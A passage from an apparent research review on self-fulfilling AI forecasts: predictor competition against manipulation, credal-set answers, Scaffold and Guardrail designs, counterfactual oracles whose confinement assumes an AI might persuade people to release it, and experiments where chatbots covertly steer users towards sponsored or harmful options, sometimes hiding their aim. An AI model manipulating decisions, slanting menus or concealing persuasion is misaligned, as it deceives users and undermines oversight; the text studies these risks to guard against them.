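Hudson tested the scheme in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually picked the action that looked best but sometimes picked others. Hudson let the training process account for how forecasts changed the decision, so that a model could learn to manipulate that decision.

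The first experiment compared ordinary training with two forms of competition, one against an identical copy of the model and one against a slightly different version, which Hudson made by randomly switching off parts of the network.

With ordinary training, the models became most accurate about the action the decision maker took, because they steered the decision maker towards actions that were easy to predict. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first, then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results levelled off early. Under both forms of competition, accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving, and the differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

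The second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different versions of the model removed this behavior faster and more completely than removing the incentive did, and the difference was significant. Competition with an identical copy worked about as well as removing the incentive. Hudson compares removing the incentive to training only on historical data, which is close to what Bengio and colleagues propose. But their Predictor would learn from such data from the start, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it would learn to manipulate.

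The results held up when Hudson used averaging, squared error, more than two predictors, a decision maker who ignored the worse half of the actions, or models first trained on historical data. All of these tests used the same kind of toy environment, with a simulated decision maker whose eight options were fixed before any predictor made a forecast.

### When the competitors also write the list

Treating the list as fixed is a much bigger assumption when the list is a menu of self-fulfilling outcomes. Two equally informed and honest predictors each expect a score of zero whether the menu contains X and Y or only Y. Competition removes the reward for leaving X out without creating one for including it. If the predictors write the menu together, any incidental habit can determine what they include.

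A predictor that knows more than its rival may have a reason to leave X out. Suppose both predictors know the true probability for X, but the rival wrongly puts Y's chance of success at 0.30. The better-informed predictor gains 0.0625 if the city picks Y and nothing if it picks X. If it controls the list, it does best to offer only Y, much as the expert in the hiring example wanted the manager to hire the developer she knew more about.

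A commenter under the LessWrong post raised a related worry about predictors that can affect the world by means other than their predictions. If everyone expects Bob to win an election, a predictor could bribe him to drop out and then forecast a win for Alice. The reply was that predictive models can only make predictions by default, but a model that writes the menu can also affect the world by choosing which outcomes to present.

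The level of detail on the list also matters. Hudson describes a diner who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. A forecast that they won't enjoy the food could lead them to order something cheap, so the predictor can still influence the meal. Entries such as "shops mostly in the north" leave similar room for influence.

Finer options make the list longer, but people do not need a separate forecast for every item. They can divide the list in half, ask what would happen if they continued choosing within each half, keep the better half and repeat. Hudson proves that this procedure preserves the incentives. For the transport plan with 20 yes-or-no features, 20 comparisons would find the best combination, and ordinary code could generate the list.

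If the list is restricted to self-fulfilling forecasts, the predictors have a role again, because somebody must say which combinations would come true. Leaving an entry out is in effect a forecast that it would not come true if the city announced it. The city will never announce an entry that was left out, so that forecast is never tested.

Designers could try to extend the competition to this step by admitting any entry that at least one predictor reports as self-fulfilling. If both predictors falsely predicted that a founder who heard 0.9 would succeed half the time, either could correct the figure, get 0.9 onto the menu and gain 0.16 when she picked it. A predictor that falsely reported an entry as self-fulfilling would lose points if she picked that entry. Hudson's proof does not cover this arrangement, because his decision maker judges options only by their outcomes, not by whether the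 announcement is true. The arrangement would also do nothing about false entries that are too unattractive for anyone to pick.

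## Whether a forecast stays true after the menu is read, and answers fixed by rule

Every check so far has treated a forecast as if people heard it alone. Founders who hear only 0.9 succeed nine times in ten, so g(0.9) equals 0.9. But a founder who picks 0.9 from a menu has also read 0.1 and 0.8. She knows that a forecast of probable failure would have been just as correct, and that she hears 0.9 only because she picked it. If knowing this makes her put in less effort, or makes her investors more cautious, the forecast of 0.9 is no longer true.

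### How people react to a whole menu

Heitzig gives the founder a reaction to sets of forecasts as well as to single ones. If the set she reads spans a range with midpoint m and width w, her chance of success is

f = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

She reacts partly as if she had heard the midpoint and partly as if she had heard nothing, and the wider the range, the more she reacts as if she had heard nothing. A single forecast has zero width, so f equals g. Heitzig made up the formula to illustrate how ambiguity might unsettle her, so it does not measure how real founders behave.

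A menu of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 has a midpoint of 0.5 and a width of 0.8. At that midpoint, g(0.5) is about 0.417, and the width gives her baseline a weight of 0.48. Her chance of success is then about 0.41, which is not on the menu.

| Forecasts she reads | Her chance if nobody then announces one of them |
|---|---|
| none | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.1, 0.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.8, 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.41 |

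The predictor can therefore influence the founder before she chooses. Leaving out 0.1 doubles her chances. Listing only 0.1 undermines her right to refuse the menu, because if she believes the forecast she has read, her chances are 0.1 whether or not she accepts it.

If she picks 0.9 and somebody announces it, the result depends on how well she can ignore the other entries. Suppose the announcement has 98% of the weight in her reaction and the menu as a whole has 2%. After an announcement of 0.9, her chance is 0.89, an error hardly anyone would notice. But 0.89 isn't self-fulfilling either, and repeated re-forecasting lowers the forecast to 0.11, which is now the only one that would come true exactly.

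If the predictor leaves out 0.1, a menu of roughly 0.80 and 0.89 stays correct after she reads it, because the menu as a whole pulls her towards 0.82 instead of 0.41. This menu is incomplete, since an announcement of about 0.13 would also come true, but adding a forecast that low would make the other two false. A predictor that hid the low forecast could truthfully give that as its excuse. In this example, the only menu that is both complete and still correct after she reads it lists 0.1 alone.

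As with small errors in g, such a slight influence matters so much here because 0.8 and 0.9 are close together.

### Letting only a committee read the menu

In Heitzig's story, the founder's investors also read the answer, and her chances depend partly on how much they invest. Designers could avoid the problem by showing the menu only to people whose own behaviour hardly affects the outcome. For example, a town council could read "shops mostly in the north" and "shops mostly in the south" in private and publish one. The developers, who make the forecast come true, would see only that forecast, as g requires.

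The founder can't do this for herself, because her confidence helps make the forecast true. She would need somebody to pick for her, such as an adviser who knows what she wants.

Keeping the menu secret has drawbacks. It has to stay secret for as long as the forecast is meant to hold, because developers who learn a year later that the south would have worked just as well may stop building in the north. Residents who never see the menu can't point out that it lacks an obvious option. With far fewer readers, a slanted menu is also less likely to be noticed.

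People may also know that a committee picks the forecasts, and trust a forecast less for that reason. Designers can allow for this by asking the predictor how people who know the procedure would react. The resulting curve is different from g and may cross the diagonal in different places or only once.

### A set that stays true however people read it

Heitzig proposes using a rule fixed in advance, so that nobody makes the choice. The rule would produce a set of probabilities, called a credal set, and the oracle would report the whole set. It is hard to define what it means for a set to come true.

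It isn't enough to require that the founder's chance, after she reads the set, lie somewhere in it. The range from 0.1 to 0.9 passes, since her chance after reading it is 0.41, but the range from 0 to 1 passes for every question and is useless. Taking the smallest set that passes doesn't help, because 0.1 alone and 0.9 alone both pass and neither contains the other. The requirement also ignores readers who believe only part of the answer.

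Heitzig therefore imposes a stronger condition. For each subset C′ of the answer C, including the empty set, which stands for no answer at all, f(C′) is the founder's chance of success if she adopted C′ and acted as though it were the whole answer. The answer is strongly self-consistent if it is exactly the set of these chances, C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

A reader then cannot make the answer false by believing only part of it. Every value in the set is also one that some reader of the set could bring about. The range from 0.05 to 0.95, for instance, covers every chance that a single forecast could give the founder, but it fails the second requirement because her chance drops to 0.05 only if she hears 0, which lies outside the range.

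There is always a smallest strongly self-consistent set. A set is sealed if each of its subsets produces a chance that lies in the set. The range from 0 to 1 is sealed. The overlap of any sealed sets is also sealed, because any subset of the overlap is a subset of each of them, so the chance it produces lies in all of them. The overlap of all sealed sets is therefore the smallest sealed set. It isn't empty, because every sealed set contains the baseline, which is the chance the empty subset produces.

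The smallest sealed set also contains only chances that its own subsets produce. If we removed any others, the remaining set would still be sealed, because each of its subsets is also a subset of the original and so produces a chance we kept. But no sealed set is smaller than the smallest one, so there were no others to remove.

This is a special case of the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which, unlike Brouwer's theorem, doesn't need a continuous reaction. The earlier event with no self-fulfilling forecast has probability 0.8 when the forecast is below 0.5, and 0.2 otherwise. If the baseline is 0.8 and people react to the midpoint of the forecasts they read, the set {0.2, 0.8} is strongly self-consistent. Readers who adopt 0.2 make the probability 0.8, and readers who adopt 0.8, or both numbers, make it 0.2.

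If the forecast has no effect on the event, the set shrinks to a single number, the ordinary forecast.

### Two answers for the founder

The smallest set can grow from nothing. The empty answer produces the baseline of 0.40. A founder who adopts 0.40 has a chance of 0.31, so 0.31 joins the set. A founder who adopts 0.31 has a chance of 0.23, and one who adopts both numbers has a chance of 0.27, so those join too. Heitzig continued on a fine grid until nothing new appeared. The result is everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. (Without a grid, the numbers get ever closer to 0.1 but never reach it, so he adds such limits to the set.)

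This set contains 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. It grows from the baseline and, like the search that starts there, never gets past 0.8.

Heitzig also offers an even-handed version, which starts from the baseline and every self-fulfilling forecast and grows in the same way. For the founder, it ends up including every value from 0.10 to 0.90. Neither version depends on which outcome the designers call "success", unlike the scoring rules that favoured whichever outcome was listed first.

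The founder could still use the range from 0.10 to 0.90 as a menu. If she settles on 0.9 and acts on it alone, she succeeds nine times in ten. If she can't quite forget the rest of the range, her chance is between 0.41 and 0.9, which is still inside it. So the interval stays true despite the 2% influence that made the separate entries false. But unlike those entries, it doesn't show her which forecasts are self-fulfilling. For example, if she settles on 0.5, her chance of success is 0.42.

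### What the rule costs

The even-handed answer is a range 80 percentage points wide. A founder deciding whether to leave her job learns very little from it, and her chance after reading it is about the same as if she had read nothing.

The smallest set is narrower but worse for her. Heitzig's formula depends only on the two ends of a set, and a set that runs from 0.10 to 0.40 leaves her with a chance of 0.22, a little over half her baseline. Although the predictor had no discretion, she would have done much better if it had told her nothing.

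Whoever picks the version therefore decides whether her chance is 0.22 or 0.41. Heitzig calls this a "real modelling decision" and leaves open which version is better. Designers would presumably choose once for all questions, which makes it hard to steer any particular founder. The choice could still disadvantage people whose baseline is low but who would do well if they heard a better forecast.

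Designers could also require the answer to be a single interval. Heitzig proves that the smallest such interval runs from the baseline to the forecast that re-forecasting eventually reaches. This holds if the reaction is continuous, a higher forecast never lowers the result, and people who hear a range never react more extremely than they would to the single numbers in it. The founder breaks the last condition in places, but her interval is still 0.10 to 0.40 because the pull towards her baseline never takes her outside it.

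A rule that stopped at the nearest stable forecast could give a founder a false answer. With a baseline of 0.6, it would give the range from 0.6 to 0.9, but a founder who adopted 0.6 would have a chance of only 0.54.

A small error in the baseline can greatly change the smallest interval. If the founder's true baseline is 0.79 instead of 0.4, the formula gives an interval from 0.10 to 0.79, and she succeeds with probability 0.53 after reading it. If someone estimates that baseline at 0.81, the formula gives an interval from 0.81 to 0.90, and she succeeds with probability 0.86. Because 0.86 lies inside the reported interval, her results would appear to confirm it even though the baseline was wrong.

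The even-handed interval is much less sensitive to the baseline, but it is calculated from the self-fulfilling forecasts, and nobody can generally confirm that a list of them is complete. However, the calculation requires only the lowest and highest, which the search from 0 and 1 finds if a higher forecast never lowers the founder's chances. Missing a forecast between those two would leave a menu incomplete but doesn't change the interval.

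All of this assumes that somebody knows the reaction function, and Heitzig's general rule requires knowing how people would react to sets of forecasts as well as to single ones. If forecasts are limited to whole percentages, there are 101 single forecasts, 5,151 ranges and more than 10³⁰ sets. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to answers that nobody receives.

An error in these estimates can change the answer even when everyone follows the rule. If the predictor underestimates the founder's chances by half a percentage point everywhere, 0.8 and 0.9 disappear from its curve, as they did from the menu. The even-handed answer then shrinks to roughly 0.09 to 0.40, and her chance after reading it drops from 0.41 to 0.22.

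Forecasts with many numbers are harder still. Heitzig shows that a finite family of many-sided shapes can approximate every convex answer, so the calculation always ends. But to guarantee an accuracy of 0.05, his construction must consider 58,080 possible directions for a side when the forecast has two numbers, and more than 10³⁰ when it has ten, as the city's bus-line forecast does.

### Criteria that people can audit

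Bengio and colleagues keep the single forecast and restrict how the Scaffold selects it. Their requirement covers every selection outside the Predictor, including whether to release an answer at all. They list acceptable criteria:

- the Predictor's score on its training objective
- its calibration on the fixed dataset
- its results on a fixed set of tests
- how closely a forecast matches the probability it would produce
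- the predicted probability of harm.

Most of these do not distinguish between the founder's three forecasts. The training score, the calibration and the test results describe the Predictor, which is the same whichever forecast the Scaffold releases. All three forecasts also match the probabilities they produce. Only predicted harm is left, so the Scaffold's choice depends on how the designers define harm. If they define it as the company failing, the Scaffold releases 0.9. If they define it as investors losing more than $10 million, and only a well-funded company could lose that much, the Scaffold may release 0.1.

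People still make this choice, but they make it before anyone asks about this founder, and they may not realise that they are choosing her future. An auditor could run the criteria on past questions to see which forecasts they select.

Bengio and colleagues add a Guardrail, which withholds a forecast if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with staying silent. If the harm is the company's failure, the odds are 3 to 2 when the founder hears nothing and 9 to 1 when she hears a forecast of 0.1. The logarithm rises by about 1.8, so a threshold of 1 would block the forecast. If a search from the baseline found only 0.1, she would hear nothing and keep her 0.4 chance of success. This protects her better than a right to refuse, because the Guardrail acts before she reads anything.

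When no forecast is self-fulfilling, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest. For the event whose probability jumps between 0.8 and 0.2, the closest forecast is 0.5. The event then has probability 0.2, so the forecast is wrong by 30 percentage points, whereas the set {0.2, 0.8} would have been correct.

Heitzig offers his rule as one of the criteria the Scaffold could use. An auditor could check it easily, because the only choice to make in advance is which kinds of set to allow. However, the rule produces a set, while the Scaffold releases a single forecast. He suggests that sets could also help the Guardrail. If the Predictor gave a range for the probability of harm, the Guardrail could release the forecast, withhold it or refer the decision elsewhere based on the upper end of that range.

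### Lists that people write

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a "low-bandwidth" design in which people rather than the oracle write the menu of allowable answers, and the oracle picks one. They make the worst-case assumption that the oracle could write some message that would persuade people to release it from confinement. If people keep the menu short and vet every answer, that message won't be on it.

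A vetted list stops the oracle from using wording and detail to influence people, but the oracle still picks from it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against the kind of question that a menu is meant for. They write that the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, because it then determines the outcome instead of describing it. They prefer questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. "Which of these two shares will do better this week?" may qualify if one company is far ahead. If the two are level, investors may buy whichever share the oracle names, and either answer would then be right.

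Restricting the oracle to a short list of answers can even give it more self-fulfilling forecasts to choose from. Suppose it may tell the founder only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Her chances after hearing these answers would be 5%, 18%, 42%, 74% and 95% respectively, so every answer would be correct once her actual chance is rounded to the nearest option on the list. Under squared error, 0% and 100% would again tie for the best score.

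Vetting answers one at a time doesn't cover their combinations. If two questions each have 32 vetted answers, there are 1,024 possible pairs, and Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that two answers can be harmless separately and dangerous together. They would run a second oracle only after settling the first one's reward. A city that picks its bus routes, fares and parking rules from three separate menus has a similar problem, because perhaps nobody has checked the combination.

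### Questions about a world in which nobody reads the answer

The other design in the same paper, the counterfactual oracle, avoids self-fulfilling forecasts. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the oracle's answer from everybody, and an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule. In all other cases the oracle gets no reward, and its operators shut it down before they read the answer. The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when its answer influenced nobody, so its best answer is the outcome it expects if nobody reads the answer.

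*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a causal diagram. The oracle's answer affects the real world, but the real world doesn't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

The founder would get the answer 0.4, her baseline. There is only one baseline, so there is no choice among answers. But when she reads 0.4, her chance falls to 0.31. The answer assumes she won't read it, though she knew when she asked that she would. Heitzig objects on these grounds to the advice to ask only counterfactual questions. He attributes that advice to *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), among others.

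Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the gap in a small experiment. They trained a simple neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, which would earn between 0 and 25 if nobody saw the forecast. When the public did see it, a company earned 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero in the erasure cases, but not in the others. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after the public read a forecast of 6. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true for that company, so the experiment doesn't test a choice among several self-fulfilling forecasts.

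How much Heitzig's objection matters depends on what people want the answer for. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that defeat themselves. If a counterfactual oracle puts the chance of a flood at 30%, the town builds a barrier and the chance falls, nobody will complain that the forecast was wrong. (That paper's own version confines the erasures to the model of the world that the system plans with, so nobody has to hide real answers.)

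The founder's 0.4 is also useful as a baseline, which she needs to decide whether to accept a menu and which Heitzig's rule uses as its starting point. Erasures also make a false baseline detectable, because they produce outcomes no forecast has influenced.

The meaning of "nobody reads the answer" is less clear. A founder who knows that an erasure has hidden her answer may behave differently from one who never asked. If her adviser then puts the same question to a second oracle, the first oracle's best answer has to allow for the answer she gets from the second, so Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle. The forum post *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that the safety of a counterfactual oracle depends on the exact counterfactual, and that the counterfactuals people have some idea how to implement are less safe than certain others.

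In *Contest*, a 2019 post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong concedes that a counterfactual answer may mean nothing in the real world, but shows how careful questions can avoid this problem. For example, people deciding which research team to fund could commit to funding two teams at random whenever an erasure hides the oracle's answer, and ask the oracle which team it expects to beat the others most consistently.

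Designers might learn the founder's reaction function in a similar way. Whenever an erasure hid the oracle's answer, ordinary code would announce a random forecast, and the oracle's reward would depend on how well it had predicted her chances after she heard that number. The oracle would then have no reason to misstate any part of the function, including the parts that matter for forecasts people would normally reject. But to give other founders an honest menu, the designers would have to deceive the founders in these cases into believing that the random number was a real forecast, since they might otherwise ignore it.

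## Experiments on forecasts, order and wording

The founder and her reactions are invented. The closest measurements of real people come from *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026). They ran four experiments, with 1,305 people in all, on what people do when they believe an AI system has already predicted their choice.

### Choosing after an AI has predicted the choice

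Participants saw two boxes and could take both or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. They didn't know the prediction, but they knew that nothing they did could now change what was in Box B.

Philosophers call this Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes earns a dollar more, whatever Box B holds. People who take only Box B give up a guaranteed dollar, perhaps because they see their choice as a sign of what the AI predicted.

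The first two experiments used real money, and the third used imagined situations, such as one in which a job seeker's preferred company makes her an offer only if an AI has predicted that she won't interview elsewhere. The table shows the share of people who took only Box B or made the equivalent choice.

| Experiment | When an AI predicted | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (200 people) | 41% | 26% with a random wheel |
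| 2 (601 people) | 45%, or 42% after a chat with the AI | 15% with a random generator |
| 3 (303 people) | 27% | 37% with a human expert, 11% with no prediction |

Across the first two experiments, the AI's supposed prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. No AI had actually made a prediction; in the first experiment, for example, the software put $3 in Box B for everyone in the AI group, so the difference came entirely from what people believed.

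Why they behaved this way is less clear. Somebody who treats her choice as evidence about the prediction should take only Box B if she thinks the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. Participants in the second experiment put its accuracy at about 62% on average, and the figure was similar for those who took only Box B and those who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how far they expect to act as they had anticipated. But some participants said they took only Box B to do the opposite of what the AI predicted. If they were right about its prediction, the box would have been empty.

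In the fourth experiment, 201 people played five rounds and learned the prediction and their earnings after each one. The AI always "predicted" Box B alone for about half of them and both boxes for the rest. Among people predicted to take both boxes, the share taking only Box B fell over the rounds to 30.6%. Among those predicted to take Box B alone, that share stayed roughly level, and the published accuracy figures imply that it ended at about 49%. The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed.

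Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but people may simply have learned from their earnings. When the AI always predicted both boxes, Box B was always empty, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing and had good reason to switch. When the AI always predicted Box B alone, people who took only that box earned $3 every time and had less reason to switch.

They also note that 30.6% is still twice the 15.3% who took only Box B with the random generator, and conclude that the AI kept some influence even after its predictions had repeatedly failed. The comparison is fairly weak, because the 15.3% comes from the second experiment, in which people played only once. Also, participants saw the prediction fail every time only if they took Box B alone in every round, and those who took it alone in the last round may not have done so in all the earlier ones.

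These results give two rough points on a reaction function. When the AI forecast "only Box B" with certainty, about 49% of people took only Box B, and when it ruled this out, about 31% still did. A straight line between those points has a slope of 0.18 and crosses the diagonal, where forecast and outcome match, once, near 0.38. The actual function could cross it more than once at unmeasured forecasts between these points, but that is less likely because the participants acted alone and could not follow one another.

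The experiments show that a single forecast can change what people do, but nobody in them saw a list of forecasts or chose which one to announce. The third experiment also raises a problem for menus. Human experts influenced people somewhat more than the AI did, so the reaction function may depend on who makes the announcement. If the predictor works out the founder's menu assuming it will make the announcement itself, but her adviser announces the chosen forecast instead, the forecast of 0.9 may no longer be correct.

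The other problem is that choosers might pick the entry they think the predictor expects. A town council that believes the predictor already knows it will choose the north may feel the matter is settled. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Position in the list

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the best recent test of how the order of AI-presented options affects choice. In the experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

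When an ordinary search page put the sponsored books at the top, people chose one 22.4% of the time, not significantly above chance. When a chatbot showed a row of books with the sponsored one first and described them all neutrally, people chose the sponsored book 26.8% of the time. Putting it first therefore raised its selection rate to about seven percentage points above chance, and hardly anyone noticed the promotion.

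Experiments on search engines and voting have found much larger effects. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* summarises the first five, all randomised, which involved 4,556 people in the United States and India. In these experiments, biased rankings shifted the preferences of between 20% and 80% of undecided voters. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* describes a later experiment with 208 people, in which votes shifted towards the favoured candidate by 44.1%.

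The research group lists several full or partial replications, including some of its own. In *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) repeated the procedure with 1,137 Americans and three topics other than elections, such as whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous. They screened out people who already had strong opinions.

The most likely reason for the difference is how much people had to read. A book buyer could take in a few short descriptions at a glance. In the voting experiment, each search result linked to a full web page, and people opened about four on average, so the ranking largely determined which arguments they read. Their rating of the favoured candidate barely changed, from 7.1 to 6.9, but their rating of the rival fell from 7.1 to 4.4.

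If this explanation is right, order should matter little for the founder, who can read three numbers in any order. It could matter a lot for a city with 100 long descriptions of its future transport system, because nobody will read them all with equal care.

The usual way to counter order effects is to shuffle the list separately for each person. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), which compares how people and AI agents choose songs, did this in some of its conditions. Choosers can still favour early entries, but different choosers see different songs first, so the preference doesn't systematically help any one song.

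Shuffling the list matters more for committees than for individuals. Suppose nine councillors see the same two entries in the same order, and each independently picks the top one 60% of the time. The top entry then wins a majority about 73% of the time. If each councillor gets a separately shuffled list, neither entry gains an advantage from its position.

Shuffling the menu helps a single chooser less. It stops the predictor from exploiting her preference for early entries, but her pick still depends partly on the random order.

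Designers might consider having a second AI model rank the entries or recommend one. In the song experiments, most language models showed weaker position bias than people did, but a model's bias can still be large. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), the models recommended a hotel two to four percentage points more often when it was first in a list of five than when it was lower down. For one older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was about 26 points. Designers would therefore have to shuffle the list for the second model too, preferably several times, and check that its answer stays the same.

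### A marked default

A menu can also come with one entry already selected. The predictor might tell the founder that it will announce 0.1 unless she picks something else.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. If two options are equally popular, an effect of 0.68 means that about 63% of people pick an option when it is the default and 37% when the other one is. A separate meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, found a similar average of 0.58 from 14 effects, with a wider interval of 0.17 to 1.00.

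The effects behind these averages vary widely. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, note that 98% of the variation across the 58 studies reflects real differences between them rather than chance, and that many of the studies found no effect or a negative one.

Researchers also dispute whether such averages are believable. Defaults are one kind of "nudge", which changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or their prices. According to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, a 2022 meta-analysis of nudges by Mertens and colleagues covered more than 200 studies and 440 effects. They reported an average effect of d = 0.43, but also found signs of publication bias, which arises when journals publish successful experiments and not failed ones.

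Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many failures are missing. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. In the two-option example, this is a drop from about 17 choices changed in every 100 to fewer than two.

| Kind of nudge | Average before correction | Average after correction | Verdict |
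|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | strong evidence against an average effect |
| Structure, which includes defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | undecided |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | moderate evidence against an average effect |

The title of the reanalysis slightly overstates its results. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, they found an average effect of 0.11 and weak evidence that nudges work. They also found that effects differed between studies in nearly every category, so some nudges may work even if the average one does not.

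Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They agree that 0.43 is implausibly large and are generally sceptical of nudges, but name defaults as one of the few exceptions. So the evidence for defaults is better than for most nudges, though the true average for defaults could well be below 0.68.

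Even if nudges have a small effect on average, a predictor that can tell which ones will work on the chooser could still steer her. Szaszi and colleagues report that, if publication bias is severe, 95% of the effects would lie within 1.00 of an average of 0.08. If this spread is real and follows a bell curve, a predictor that could pick the most effective of ten such nudges would achieve an average effect of about 0.87, larger than the published average for defaults. But much of the spread may come from publication bias, and nobody has shown that a predictor can identify the best nudge in advance.

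Giving people more time to decide is a promising countermeasure. In four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, White and colleagues studied defaults that selected a socially desirable action, such as donating. These defaults promoted the action when people had to decide quickly but made little or no difference when they had longer. Designers could also leave every box empty and require an active choice, although people would still need to know what happens if they pick nothing.

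Marking one answer as best may have less effect than selecting it for people. In the voting experiment, a second group of 213 people saw an answer box above the biased rankings. The shift in votes was 48.7%, compared with 44.1% without the box, which is not a significant difference. But they opened 3.4 pages on average, compared with 4.3 without the box, so a highlighted answer may make choosers read less of the menu.

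### What an entry's wording can do

"Nine companies in ten like yours succeed" and "one company in ten like yours fails" contain the same forecast. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that rewording the same options in this way can change what people choose. Recent experiments with language models have mostly tested a broader kind of influence, in which the model praises some options and warns against others.

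Salvi and colleagues tested this in the same bookshop. In three further versions, they told the chatbot to steer people towards the sponsored books. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed nothing scored zero.

| How the software promoted books | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Put them at the top of a search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
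| Put them first in the chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuaded | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuaded, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuaded and hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasion added 34 percentage points to the effect of first place alone. Shuffling the menu while letting the predictor write the descriptions would therefore have addressed only the effect of order, which was the smaller problem. The five language models, all current in early 2026, did not differ significantly from one another.

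The chatbots rarely made things up. They mostly used emotional praise, matched the sponsored book to what the person had said about themselves, and added caveats about the other books. They also wrote less about the other books. Conversations with more of these caveats were more likely to end with the person choosing the sponsored book, but conversations with more praise were not measurably more likely to. The caveats may not have caused the choices, because the chatbots chose which tactics to use.

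The persuaded readers did not seem to regret their choices much. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in place of the book, and 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping them fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups.

A predictor has less scope to influence a chooser through a menu than in a conversation, where it can respond to what the chooser says. The books also cost between $3 and $10, and one novel is often a reasonable substitute for another.

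Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested options that differed more. Their 233 participants rated one good and three harmful ways of handling an imagined situation, before and after talking to an AI. In financial scenarios, an AI with a hidden aim moved people towards a harmful option in about 61% of cases, compared with 28% for a neutral AI. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%.) For emotional problems, such as a conflict with somebody, the figures were 42% and 13%.

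Giving the AI a list of proven psychological tactics did not increase these shifts. A predictor would therefore need only a goal and permission to write the text, not special training in persuasion. Most participants still rated the manipulative AI as helpful.

A description can also be slanted unintentionally. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had language models summarise product reviews and news interviews. About 22% of the summaries were more positive, more negative or more neutral than the original. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a related test in which 70 people read either reviews or summaries. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews.

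The 32-point gap is not typical, because the researchers picked examples in which the tone had changed drastically. When models in the first set of tests changed the tone of a product review, they most often turned a positive one neutral. They turned a negative review positive only about 1% to 2% of the time. Most of the models were small or several years old, so the rates may differ for current ones.

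### Labels, warnings and showing both sides

Warnings have had disappointing results. In the bookshop, sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5% when people were told that the chatbot would promote some books and those books were labelled. The difference was not significant, and it may have had another cause, since the two groups took part about two weeks apart. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments.

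The chatbot had less influence when it concealed its aim. People then chose sponsored books about 21 points more often than chance, compared with 41 points when it didn't conceal its aim. Monitoring for obvious persuasion could therefore make a predictor's influence weaker but harder to notice.

Another remedy is to require every description to include both strengths and weaknesses. Choi, Ghose and colleagues tested this in *When AI Disclosure Backfires* with 152,634 visitors to an Asian car-sales website between November 2024 and August 2025. Some visitors saw a review summary that listed a car's strengths and weaknesses, some saw one that listed only its strengths, and a control group saw no summary. Each summary had either no author label or one attributing it to an AI or a human editor.

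| Label on the summary | Purchases with strengths and weaknesses | Purchases with strengths only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 85 |
| Human editor | 97 | 110 |
| AI | 38 | 87 |

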